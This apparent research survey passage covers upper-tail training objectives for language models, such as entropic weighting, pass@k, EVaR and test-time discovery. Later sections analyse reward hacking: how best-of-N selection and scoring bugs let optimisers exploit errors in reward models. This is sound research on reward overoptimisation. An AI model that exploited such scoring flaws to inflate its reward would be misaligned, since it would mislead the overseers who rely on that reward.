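Entropic training weights each answer without forming groups of k. Jiang and colleagues compute exp(βr) for each answer, where r is its reward, then divide by the batch average, subtract 1 and divide by β. With β = 2 and the fraction of tests passed as the reward, the five programs get weights of −0.34, −0.26, −0.14, 0.04 and 0.70. The program that passes three tests now has a weight close to zero.

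Raising β makes the best answer's probability grow faster only up to a point. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with rewards 1, 0.6 and 0 and probabilities 1%, 79% and 20%. Training on expected reward can make the best answer less likely at first. The middle answer scores above the average of 0.484 and is so common that its probability rises fast enough to reduce the best answer's. Jiang and colleagues prove that this can happen with a softmax policy, which has one adjustable number per answer, and that a large enough β prevents it. They also prove that, beyond some point, raising β further slows improvement. In the example, the best answer's advantage rises from 0.52 when β is near zero to 2.8 at β = 8, peaks at about 5.5 near β = 15, and falls to 1 at β = 100.

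Sampling adds further error. At a high β, the exact weight of the best answer, before subtracting 1 and dividing by β, is close to 100, the inverse of its probability. A batch of 16 answers usually won't include the best answer. Even when it does, the estimated weight can't exceed 16, because the batch average in the denominator includes that answer. So the average update is much too small, and most of it comes from the few batches that contain the best answer.

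Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who train on one scientific problem at a time, don't divide by β, so their weights don't shrink as β grows. They found a large β made training unstable early on. Later, when the model's solutions all score nearly the same, a small β makes the advantages almost vanish. They therefore adjust β for each group of attempts that start from the same earlier solution. They choose the β at which the weights, rescaled to sum to one, have a KL divergence of ln 2 (about 0.69) from equal weights.

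A distribution that gives equal weight to half the attempts and none to the rest has exactly this divergence. In a group of 64, if one attempt stands out and the others tie, it gets about 31% of the total weight, so a single lucky result can't determine the whole update. The rule sets a larger β when rewards are close together. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant or adding a constant to them doesn't change the advantages, so they don't depend on the reward's units as they would with a fixed β. The method also leaves each attempt out of the average in its own denominator. Some bias remains, partly because β still depends on the whole batch.

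This rule is closely related to entropic value at risk, or EVaR. The upper-tail version of EVaR is the minimum, over positive β, of

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)] + (1/β) log(1/α).

The derivative with respect to β is zero at the minimum, which implies that the reweighted distribution there has a KL divergence of ln(1/α) from the policy. Yuksekgonul and colleagues use a divergence of ln 2, which corresponds to α = 1/2. Their update for each starting solution therefore has the same direction as the gradient of EVaR at α = 1/2, apart from sampling error and the KL penalty.

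*Risk‑Seeking Reinforcement Learning via Multi‑Timescale EVaR Optimization* (Ganguly, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) maximises entropic value at risk (EVaR) directly, using an algorithm that updates different quantities at different speeds. In such algorithms, auxiliary quantities typically change faster than the policy, so they nearly settle before the policy moves far. Running estimates also combine data from many batches, which reduces the influence of any one batch but makes the estimates lag when the policy changes quickly.

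## What upper-tail training changes in language models and search systems

Researchers took up these methods largely because of a side effect of training on expected reward. This training usually helps a model solve more problems in one attempt, but with a hundred attempts at each problem, the model often solves fewer than it did before training. Researchers call this sharpening, in which the model concentrates on answers it already finds easily and some of its rare successes become rarer.

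### How ordinary training loses rare successes

Bagirov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with GRPO on programming-contest problems, using the fraction of tests passed as the reward. On evaluation problems from the same collection, pass@1 rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, while pass@128 fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of coding problems, pass@1 rose from 21.1% to 26.8%, while pass@128 fell from 51.0% to 49.3%. Yang Yue and colleagues had reported the same pattern in 2025 for mathematics, coding and visual reasoning.

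Pass@128 is very sensitive to changes in small success rates. If a model's success rate on a problem falls from 2% to 0.2%, its pass@1 drops by less than two points, but its pass@128 drops from about 92% to 23%. A modest gain on easier problems can hide this loss in the average pass@1.

However, a low pass@128 doesn't always come from sharpening. When Bagirov and colleagues rewarded only programs that passed every test, the model got worse at any number of attempts, with pass@1 on the contest problems falling to 9.2% and pass@128 to 22.7%.

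### The best policy for pass@k

With a KL penalty of strength λ, the policy that maximises expected reward multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(R/λ) and rescales. Matrenok and colleagues prove that the best policy for pass@k has the same form, except that each prompt has its own effective penalty:

λ_eff = λ / [k(1 − p\*)^(k−1)].

Here p\* is the best policy's own success probability. The divisor, which is the slope of pass@k at p\*, falls as success becomes more likely, so the effective penalty is weak on hard prompts and strong on easy ones. Keeping λ fixed and multiplying the reward for a correct answer by k(1 − p\*)^(k−1) gives the same policy.

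The remaining unknown is p\*. If the reference policy succeeds with probability p₀, then p\* solves

log[p\*/(1 − p\*)] = log[p₀/(1 − p₀)] + k(1 − p\*)^(k−1)/λ.

The left side rises with p\* and the right side falls, so there is exactly one solution. For example, with λ = 0.5 and k = 4, a prompt that the reference policy solves 5% of the time starts with log-odds of success of −2.94. At p\* = 0.341, the last term is 8 × 0.659³, or about 2.29, which raises the log-odds to −0.66, equivalent to a success rate of 34.1%. The table gives the solution for this prompt and three others.

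| Starting success rate | Best policy for expected reward | Best policy for pass@4 | Effective penalty for pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 14.0% | 0.20 |
| 5% | 28.0% | 34.1% | 0.44 |
| 30% | 76.0% | 51.6% | 1.10 |
| 80% | 96.7% | 80.9% | 17.9 |

If these four prompts are equally common, the first policy averages 50% on pass@1 and 69% on pass@4, while the second averages 45% and 80%. So pass@4 training makes the policy somewhat less reliable on easy prompts but gives it a real chance of solving the hardest one.

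A prompt that the reference policy never solves stays unsolved under both objectives, because the KL divergence is infinite if the trained policy gives any probability to an answer the reference policy never produces. The formula also leaves the relative frequencies of a prompt's correct answers unchanged for any k.

These exact solutions don't explain the losses that Bagirov and colleagues measured. The best policy for expected reward has a higher success rate than the reference policy on every prompt that the reference policy sometimes solves, so its pass@k is higher at every k. A fall in pass@128 must come from something the formula leaves out, such as incomplete training, noisy updates, or the way changing a network's answers to one prompt also changes its answers to others. Matrenok and colleagues suggest that concentrating on a known solution is easier for a language model than learning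 to solve a problem it almost always fails.

### Graded rewards

The best policy for max@k replaces each reward with its max@k training weight, calculated from the policy's own reward distribution. No single penalty per prompt gives this policy. Finding its reward distribution requires a good estimate of the reference policy's whole reward distribution on each prompt.

The calculation is much simpler if the reward is the answer's win rate against the reference policy, because one function then covers every prompt, provided the reward distribution is continuous. At λ = 0.5, training on the expected win rate multiplies the probability of the worst answer by 0.31, the median answer by 0.85 and the best by 2.31. For max@4, the factors are 0.76, 0.81 and 2.76. Training on max@4 therefore lowers the probabilities of poor and middling answers by similar factors and raises mainly those of the best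 answers.

Win rates work less well when many answers tie, as they do when the reward is the share of tests passed. Suppose 95% of the reference policy's programs for a problem fail every test. A failing program then has a win rate of 0.95, because it scores at least as high as 95% of the reference programs, and a perfect program's win rate is only 0.05 higher. On an easy problem where only 5% of programs fail, a perfect program's win rate is 0.95 higher than a failing one's. Training on the expected win rate can therefore give hard problems very little weight.

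### KAPPO

Matrenok and colleagues turn these formulas into a training method called KAPPO. Before training starts, KAPPO samples 30 answers to each prompt from the starting model, estimates the success rate or reward distribution, and stores the resulting penalty or reward. A method designed for expected reward can then train on these values, even if it generates only one new answer per prompt.

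This preparation takes little time compared with training. Generating 30 answers to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions, took about half an hour (225,000 answers in total), while a training run took 10 to 12 hours. But 30 answers are too few to measure very low success rates. If the starting model solves a problem 1% of the time, there is a 74% chance that all 30 answers are wrong and the problem looks impossible.

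The researchers trained two models on MATH: OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT, whose training data is public, and Qwen3-4B-Base. They tested both on AIME 2026, a harder mathematics competition held after the models' release. They applied KAPPO to A\*PO, which fits the model to the formula for the best policy using one new answer per prompt, and to DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Setting k = 1 gives the ordinary version of each method.

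A\*PO was tested with k = 1, 2 and 4. The ordinary version (k = 1) usually, but not always, improved pass@1 the most. Its advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew, and the versions with larger k overtook it. DPO showed the same pattern with k = 1 and 2.

Results on code were similar. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on LeetCode problems and tested it on hard LiveCodeBench problems, using the win-rate version of KAPPO with both A\*PO and GRPO. Given enough attempts, the starting model caught up with the version trained at k = 1, but the versions trained at k = 2 and 4 kept more of their lead over it. Because scores on code often tie, some of this difference may come from the low weight that the k = 1 win-rate objective gives to hard problems.

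KAPPO with A\*PO also performed about as well as PKPO on the hardest level of MATH at k = 2 and 4, while generating one new answer per prompt instead of k. PKPO needs at least k answers per prompt, and its updates are noisiest at that minimum, so the comparison is better evidence that KAPPO saves computation than that it equals PKPO at its best.

The mathematics runs with A\*PO also used a much weaker KL penalty than the worked example, with λ between 0.00025 and 0.001. At λ = 0.0005, the exact best policy for expected reward multiplies the odds of success by exp(2000). That policy would succeed on almost every attempt at almost every prompt the starting model ever solves, leaving nothing for pass@k training to improve. Yet at k = 4 the reward multiplier is still about 25 times larger for a prompt with a starting success rate of 0.1% than for one at 95%. KAPPO's benefit in practice therefore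 probably comes from how it divides a limited amount of training between prompts and how well the results carry over to new problems.

### Measured gains and costs

Takashiro and colleagues optimised max@k directly, using groups of answers. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B at k = 2, then sampled 1,024 answers to each problem in five mathematics benchmarks. GRPO was competitive with very few attempts, but their method did better with moderate and large numbers. Its average pass@256 was 2.4% higher than PKPO's on the Llama model and 5.2% higher on the Qwen model. Their method differs from PKPO only in having a baseline that makes some weights negative, so this result is evidence against the view that PKPO benefits from having no negative weights.

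For graded rewards on code, Bagirov and colleagues report max@k gains of up to 3.7 percentage points over other training methods, including improvements at small k. Using the entropic objective, Jiang and colleagues found higher pass@k on six mathematics benchmarks, while pass@1 stayed the same or improved. Upper-tail training therefore doesn't always lower pass@1. Ordinary training can stall on hard prompts before it reaches the best policy for its own objective, and giving those prompts more weight may then improve results for any number of attempts.

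*RiskPO* (2025), by Tao Ren and colleagues, instead emphasises the lower part of the reward distribution. It combines several questions into a bundle, so that the total score can take more than two values, and trains on a weighted mixture of regions of the distribution of these totals. Ren and colleagues argue that this risk-averse update slows the loss of variety in the model's answers. Both this method and upper-tail training move training effort towards hard questions, because they apply to different distributions. Hard questions tend to be at the bottom of the scores across many bundles, while the rare successes on a hard question are at the top of the scores across many attempts at it.

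### Training on a single problem

The entropic objective has produced its most striking results in searches for a single record-setting solution. TTT-Discover (Yuksekgonul et al.) trains a model on the one problem it is trying to solve. Training runs for 50 steps and uses the adaptive β. At each step, the model makes 512 attempts in eight groups of 64, and each group starts from one earlier solution.

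The search procedure scores each of these earlier solutions by the best reward so far among attempts that started from it, plus a bonus that is larger for solutions with a high reward and for those it has rarely tried. Earlier methods of this kind used the average reward of later attempts instead of the best, so here both the search and the training aim at the upper tail.

The main experiments used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and cost about $500 per run. For comparison, the researchers drew 25,600 answers from the untrained model, the same number of attempts as in a run, and kept the best.

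| Problem | Better direction | Earlier record | Best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap | lower | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul on an A100 processor, microseconds | lower | 4,531.5 | 9,219.7 | 2,198.2 |
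| TriMul on an H100 processor, microseconds | lower | 1,371.1 | 5,390.3 | 1,161.2 |
| MLA-Decode, microseconds | lower | 1,653.8 | 2,286.0 | 1,669.1 |

The Erdős problem concerns splitting the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal sets. For each possible difference, one counts the pairs with that difference that have one number from each set. The question is how small the largest count can be, as a fraction of n, when n is large. TTT-Discover found a function that proves a tighter upper bound on this fraction than any previously known. Ordinary sampling from the same model also beat the earlier record, by more than a third of TTT-Discover's margin.

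Sampling was much less effective on TriMul, a matrix operation used to predict protein structures. On the H100, the best sampled program took nearly four times as long as the best human program, while TTT-Discover's program was about 15% quicker than the best human program. On the A100, TTT-Discover's program took about half the time of the best human program, although the training reward measured speed only on the H100.

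TTT-Discover did not set a record on three tasks. It fell short of the record on the second autocorrelation inequality. On MLA-Decode, an operation from DeepSeek's language models, its programs were slightly slower than the best human entry on each of three test machines (the table gives the first), and the researchers claim no significant improvement. With a smaller model, it matched the best known circle packings.

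These results combine the effects of training and search. To separate them, Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed or changed parts of the method on TriMul and measured H100 runtimes with their own evaluator.

| Training objective | Choice of starting solution | Best runtime, microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic, adaptive β | full search procedure | 1,203 |
| Entropic, β fixed at 2 | full search procedure | 1,484 |
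| Expected reward | full search procedure | 1,986 |
| No training | full search procedure | 2,061 |
| Entropic, adaptive β | simpler procedure with some random choices | 1,329 |
| Entropic, adaptive β | always from scratch | 5,274 |
| Expected reward | always from scratch | 5,329 |
| No training | always from scratch | 5,352 |

On this task, changing the objective from expected reward to adaptive entropic cut the runtime by 39% with the full search procedure, which lets the model build on its earlier solutions. Without that reuse, the same change cut the runtime by only 1%. Reuse alone, with no training, cut it by more than 60%.

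Fixing β at 2 still did better than optimising expected reward, but fell short of the human record of 1,371 microseconds. These results are the best programs from individual runs on one task, so small differences could be due to chance. The researchers also say that more tuning might improve the weaker versions.

### Loss of variety under an upper-tail objective

Even with an entropic objective, a model can settle on one kind of solution. Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, ran a small version of TTT-Discover on four mathematical problems, using Qwen3-8B and six steps of 64 attempts. They sorted the correct solutions into families by algorithm. By the last step, one family made up 82% to 93% of solutions on each problem.

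They measured variety by the entropy of the families' shares, which is zero if every solution belongs to one family and one bit if two families are equally common. The average entropy at the last step was about 0.65 bits, roughly that of an 83–17 split between two families. Their own method, UG-TTT, ended with 1.42 bits, equivalent to about 2.7 equally common families.

Riaz and colleagues attribute the collapse to training on expected reward, which they say favours safe solutions, but their baseline already used the entropic objective with an adaptive β. Their experiment is therefore evidence that an upper-tail objective can lead to a collapse.

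A calculation suggests why. On a single prompt with pass-or-fail rewards, the gradients of pass@k and the entropic objective are positive multiples of the gradient of expected reward. If there is no KL penalty and the steps are small, all three objectives move the policy along the same path at different speeds.

Suppose a softmax policy can give three answers: two correct ones with probabilities of 30% and 10%, and a wrong one with 60%. Training increases the more common correct answer's probability more because the model produces that answer more often. When the total success rate reaches 95%, the more common correct answer has risen to about 87% and the other has fallen to about 8%, so the ratio between them has grown from 3 to about 11. Pass@k training delays this concentration, because it slows down as the success rate rises, but never reverses it. If correct answers have different rewards,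 as in TTT-Discover, a large β pushes the policy even more strongly towards the best one found so far.

UG-TTT adds a separate incentive for exploration. It trains five adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to the same fixed model, and measures how much their next-token predictions disagree. Disagreement suggests that the model has not yet learned what to do at that point, whereas uncertainty that all five adapters share may only mean that several continuations are reasonable. Attempts with more disagreement get a larger training weight. Another term in the objective keeps the adapters from becoming alike.

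| Problem (higher reward is better) | Final variety, baseline | Final variety, UG-TTT | Best reward, baseline | Best reward, UG-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | 0.70 bits | 1.71 bits | 0.6381 | 0.6406 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.50 bits | 1.12 bits | 0.8532 | 0.8563 |
| Packing 26 circles | 0.70 bits | 1.23 bits | 2.6302 | 2.6359 |
| Erdős minimum overlap | 0.67 bits | 1.62 bits | 2.6174 | 2.6167 |

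Variety more than doubled on average, but the best reward changed by less than half a percent on every problem and fell slightly on the Erdős problem. The experiments used only one random seed, so differences this small may not be repeatable. On circle packing, UG-TTT matched the best known result after only 384 attempts.

It is also unclear how much of the extra variety comes from the uncertainty bonus. The five adapters take turns generating attempts, so keeping them different could produce more varied solutions even without a bonus. In the one ablation, on circle packing, Riaz and colleagues removed the term that keeps the adapters apart. Disagreement between the adapters fell by a factor of more than 3,000, which also eliminated the bonus, and the best reward dropped back to 2.6302. Separating the two effects would require a run that keeps the adapters apart but gives no bonus for disagreement.

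## How scoring errors collect at the top of the reward distribution

If the reward score contains errors, choosing the highest-scoring answer favours overrated answers as well as better ones. This happens even in best-of-N sampling, where the model stays fixed.

### Why the best score overstates its value

An answer's proxy reward is its true value V plus an error X. If V and X are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), their sum has a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The highest of 100 standard normal draws is about 2.51 on average, so the highest-scoring of 100 answers has an expected proxy reward of 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55.

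The true value V and the error X have the same distribution and contribute to the score in the same way, so among answers with a score of u, each averages u/2. The highest-scoring of 100 answers has a true value of about 1.77 on average, and the other 1.77 of its score is error. Over all 100 answers the errors average zero, so the overstatement comes entirely from selecting the highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

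*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for cases where the variances differ. True value V makes up a share Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)) of the expected score, where X is the error. If the error's standard deviation is half that of the true value, the highest-scoring of 100 answers scores 2.80 and has a true value of 2.24. If it is twice as large as that of the true value, the score rises to 5.61 and the true value falls to 1.12. Selecting by an exact score would give an answer with a true value of 2.51.

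When scoring errors are normally distributed, drawing more answers still improves the chosen answer, but slowly. The expected maximum of N standard normal draws is at most √(2 log N), a classical bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to analyse best-of-N. Increasing the number of answers from 100 to 10,000 raises the true value of the chosen answer from 1.77 to 2.72.

### When the error takes over

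This depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error X is heavy-tailed if, for every positive t, exp(tx)·P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, and power laws are heavy-tailed. Replacing the normal error with one whose density is (2/π)/(1 + x²)² shows the difference. The new error also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but its density falls only as 1/x⁴ far from zero. The table gives the expected score and true value of the best answer.

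| Answers drawn | Score, normal error | Value, normal error | Score, heavy-tailed error | Value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.3 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 17.5 | 0.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 81 | 0.06 |

With the heavy-tailed error, going from 100 answers to a million raises the score almost twentyfold but removes nearly all the value. An answer can score 10 with a value of 5 and an error of 5, or with a value of 0 and an error of 10. The first combination is e²⁵ times as likely as the second if errors are normal, but the second is about 18,000 times as likely as the first with the heavy-tailed error. In the heavy-tailed case, answers that score 3 have an average value of about 1.5, while those that score 20 average only about 0.2.

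Exponential errors are the borderline case. An error one unit larger is always rarer by the same factor, so raising the required score eventually stops increasing the average value of the answers that reach it. If the value is standard normal and the error is exponential with standard deviation 1, that average levels off at 1.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same sum under several distributions. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They call the effect weak if further selection is useless and strong if it is harmful. When the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors are exponential, the goal levels off as selection increases. With power-law errors, selection at first improves the goal, but further selection brings it back to the average it would have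 had with no selection.

The decline comes from how far items overshoot the cut-off. An item with a lower true value reaches the cut-off only with a larger error, and when a power-law error exceeds a given level, the average excess is proportional to that level. Among the items that pass, those with the lowest true values therefore tend to have the highest scores.

In this setting, harm can begin once the selected share is smaller than roughly ε, the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal. If a measure has a 0.99 correlation with the goal, ε is about 0.14, so selecting less than the top 14% could do harm. But the threshold depends heavily on the distributions. In an example where both goal and error follow power laws, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that harm starts only when selection keeps about one item in four million, although ε is 1/256. If the goal has the heavier tail,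 high scores mostly reflect real value and stricter selection keeps helping.

### What the general theorems assume

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of these results. They assume that value and error are independent, keep only answers whose score exceeds a threshold, and raise the threshold without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense than the definition above, and the value's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average value of the remaining answers approaches the average over all answers. If the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential, and value has no upper limit, the average value of the remaining answers grows without limit.

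Whether the error is independent of value matters as much as how heavy its tails are. In one counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, value is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 for answers worth between −1 and 1 and zero for all others. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of value, but nearly all very high scores belong to answers worth at most 1. (As the score threshold rises, the average value of the answers above it approaches 1, not the 0 that Kwa and colleagues give, because within that range a better answer needs less error to reach the same score.) El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of value but heavier tails for worse outcomes. Selecting more strongly for high scores then lowers the average value without limit.

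Kwa and colleagues also show that a small KL divergence from the reference policy does not protect against heavy tails, even if value and error are dependent. If the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any average score, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches that score within that limit. For example, with the heavy-tailed error above, a policy could give a probability of 0.1% to answers with an error above 10,000 and otherwise behave like the reference policy. Its average score would be about 15 higher, its average value would be unchanged, and its KL divergence would be only about 0.02. Other policies also have high penalised reward, so the theorem doesn't show that training would find policies like this one.

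### Win rate and KL divergence of best-of-N

Best-of-N itself moves a fixed distance from the reference policy. If no two answers tie, the percentile u of the chosen answer's score has density N·u^(N−1), the same weighting that max@k gives to quantiles. Two formulas follow, which Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) give in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*:

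win rate = N/(N+1), and KL divergence = log N − (N−1)/N.

The win rate is the chance that the chosen answer outscores one fresh answer from the same model. The fresh answer wins only if it is the best of all N+1, which has probability 1/(N+1), so the win rate is N/(N+1). The KL divergence is the average of log(N·u^(N−1)). Since log u averages −1/N under the density above, the divergence is log N − (N−1)/N. At N = 100, the win rate is 99.0% and the divergence is 3.6. Gui and colleagues show that no policy with the same divergence has a win rate more than one percentage point higher.

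This win rate is calculated from the proxy's own scores, so it would be 99% even if those scores were pure noise. With 100 answers, the chosen one comes from the top 1% of scores 63% of the time, so the proxy's accuracy there matters far more than its accuracy on ordinary answers. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) gives this as the reason best-of-N can overoptimise a reward model that works well on the reference model's typical answers.

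The divergence grows only logarithmically with N. In an early account of the method, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning could typically reach a divergence of about 10 on tasks such as summarisation before true performance began to fall, and best-of-N would need about 60,000 answers to reach the same divergence. But divergence is a poor measure of danger. In the heavy-tailed example, the best of 10,000 answers has lost most of the value that the best of 100 had, at a divergence of only 8.2.

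### A rise followed by a fall

True performance can decline even if every score is bounded. Suppose a model gives a correct answer 25% of the time, with a score of 1, and a wrong answer 74% of the time, with a score of 0. The remaining 1% of its answers are also wrong, but they trigger a scoring bug and get 10. Best-of-N returns a correct answer if at least one answer is correct and none triggers the bug, which has probability

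0.99^N − 0.74^N.

This rises from 25% at N = 1 to about 86% at N = 12, then falls to 37% at N = 100 and 5% at N = 300. The result would be the same whether the bug gave a score of 1.01 or a million, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores within each batch.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that in curves of this kind, expected true reward changes direction at most once as N increases. They state this for any bounded true reward, but the proof also requires that average true reward change direction at most once as the proxy's percentile rises. The bug example meets this condition because average true reward is 0 up to the 74th percentile, 1 from there to the 99th, and 0 above that.

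The conclusion can fail if true reward changes direction more times as the score rises. Suppose answers are correct between the 50th and 90th percentiles and again above the 99th. Best-of-N is then right 41% of the time at N = 1, 61% at N = 5, 40% at N = 50 and 99% at N = 500. Khalaf and colleagues' tuning method, HedgeTune, looks for a single peak and could stop too early here. They also describe reward hacking as inevitable, but their theorem allows true reward to keep rising. The only inevitable outcome is that the result approaches the true value of the highest-scoring answers as N grows.

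### Measurements with real reward models

Gao and colleagues published influential measurements of this decline in 2022. Human judgements are expensive, so they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward and trained smaller proxies on its preferences. For best-of-N, the true reward closely followed the curve

d(a − bd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and then declines. They chose this formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies and more preference data gave better true rewards, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

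As Gao and colleagues point out, independent normal errors can't explain a decline in true value, because with such errors it would keep rising with the score. The errors must either have a different distribution or depend on the quality of the answer.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The distributions looked roughly normal, except that an outlier made the result for Starling on random tokens ambiguous. They also searched directly for inputs with extreme scores. The best one scored only about 1.9 above the average, and Llama was so unlikely to write it that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.

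The tests are reassuring, but a sample of 30,000 is too small to show much about errors that occur once in a million answers, and the researchers measured scores rather than errors. They suspect that the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments came from dependence between error and value.

More recent measurements support that explanation. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider tasks where every answer is either correct or incorrect, and model best-of-N as a comparison between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Let p be the share of correct answers and q the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one. Sampling two answers instead of one changes accuracy by p(1−p)(2q−1), which is an improvement if q is above one half. For large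 N, only the upper tails of the two groups' score distributions matter.

If both groups have normal scores, accuracy first rises and then falls when correct answers have the higher mean but incorrect answers have the larger standard deviation. The highest incorrect score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

N\* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

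Suppose the means differ by 1 and correct answers have a standard deviation of 1. N\* is about 7 if incorrect answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, and about 3,000 if their standard deviation is 1.25. The formula ignores the share of correct answers, so it gives only the rough scale of the turning point.

Yano and colleagues used six recent reward models that rank highly on a standard benchmark to score answers to problems in mathematics, formal proof and code, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers had higher average scores, but under most of the reward models the scores of incorrect answers often had higher variance. In some settings, accuracy levelled off or fell as the batch size N grew, even though larger batches were more likely to contain a correct answer.

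These scores could be misleading even without heavy tails, because they varied more on wrong answers than on right ones. The larger variance alone doesn't prove that wrong answers win at the top, since that inference assumes roughly normal scores, but the observed declines in accuracy are direct evidence that they do. The answers came from older models, including Pythia-12B and Llama-3-8B, so the frequency of the problem may differ in current systems.

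### Adding a scoring bug to the choice

The same kind of bug shows how the objectives differ when an optimiser compares whole reward distributions. Suppose the earlier options A (1/2 for certain) and B (1 with probability 1/4, otherwise 0) are scored accurately. Option C is always worth 0, but a scoring bug awards it 10 with probability 1%.

| Objective | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
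| True average value | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | A |
| Expected reward | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | A |
| 0.8-quantile | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | B |
| 0.995-quantile | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | C |
| Upper-tail mean, α = 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.25 | B |
| Upper-tail mean, α = 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | C |
| max@3 | 0.5 | 0.578 | 0.297 | B |
| max@10 | 0.5 | 0.944 | 0.956 | C |
| Entropic, β = 3 | 0.5 | 0.584 | 8.5 | C |

Under max@k, C scores 10 × (1 − 0.99^k) and overtakes B at k = 10. Under the upper-tail mean, C overtakes B when α falls below 0.1. The entropic objective is the most vulnerable to scoring errors. It ranks C first at any β above about 0.28, well below the β at which it would rank B above A.

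Maximising expected reward also fails if the bug awards more than 50, because C's mean then rises above 0.5 and C beats A. C's 0.8-quantile stays at 0 even if the bug awards a million. The size of an error doesn't affect the τ-quantile as long as the error's probability is at most 1−τ. At τ = 0.995, this limit is 0.5%, so a bug with a 1% chance determines the choice.

A scoring bug that is too rare to raise a quantile by itself can still raise it when combined with real successes. If a policy legitimately earns a reward of 1 in 19% of cases and 0 in the rest, its 0.8-quantile is 0. Adding a bug that awards 10 in another 2% of cases raises the quantile to 1.

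Quantiles are also vulnerable to small, widespread errors. Suppose option D is always worth 0, but its score has a standard normal error. Its expected reward is 0, so an average-maximiser correctly prefers A. But D's 0.8-quantile (0.84), upper-tail mean at α = 0.4 (0.97), max@3 (0.85) and entropic value at β = 3 (1.5) are all above A's 0.5. An upper-tail objective counts noise in the score as a chance of high reward, so it favours the options the scorer measures least reliably.

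### When optimising a proxy is safe

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any proxy is hackable over the set of all stochastic policies. This follows from the linearity of expected reward. To be safe, a proxy has to get the relative sizes of rewards right as well as their order.

Suppose three outcomes have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and a proxy ranks them correctly but scores them 0, 1 and 2. A gamble that gives the best outcome 40% of the time and the worst otherwise has an average true reward of 1.2 but an average proxy score of 0.8. Getting the middle outcome for certain gives 1 on both measures. An optimiser that follows the proxy from the gamble to the certain outcome therefore lowers the average true reward.

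The general proof uses the same geometry. Policies with the same expected true reward form a flat surface in the space of possible policies, and so do policies with the same expected proxy reward. If the two surfaces through some policy don't coincide, moving the policy in some direction between them raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. In tasks with many steps, the argument applies to how often a policy takes each action in each state, because expected reward is linear in those frequencies.

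Skalse and colleagues show that the result still holds when only good policies are considered, meaning those within any fixed distance of the best achievable reward. It also holds for policies that are almost deterministic. Both sets contain small regions in which a policy can be varied in any direction. With a finite list of policies, however, useful unhackable proxies always exist, provided the policies differ in how often they take some action.

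Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, because a reversed pair of policies counts even if an optimiser is very unlikely to move between them.

Quantiles depend only on how outcomes rank, so if the proxy ranks every outcome correctly, a policy with a higher proxy quantile also has a higher true quantile. In the example with rewards of 0, 1 and 3, the gamble has the higher 0.8-quantile and the certain outcome has the higher median, whichever set of scores one uses. Max@k, upper-tail means and the entropic objective also depend on how much better the top outcomes are, so a proxy that ranks outcomes correctly can still rank policies wrongly on these objectives.

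A quantile maximiser can still choose the wrong option if the proxy misranks top outcomes, as happens with option C at τ = 0.995. If the proxy ranks outcomes correctly, the maximiser picks the option with the highest true quantile, but that option may not have the highest true average.

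## Does training for the best outcome increase reward hacking?

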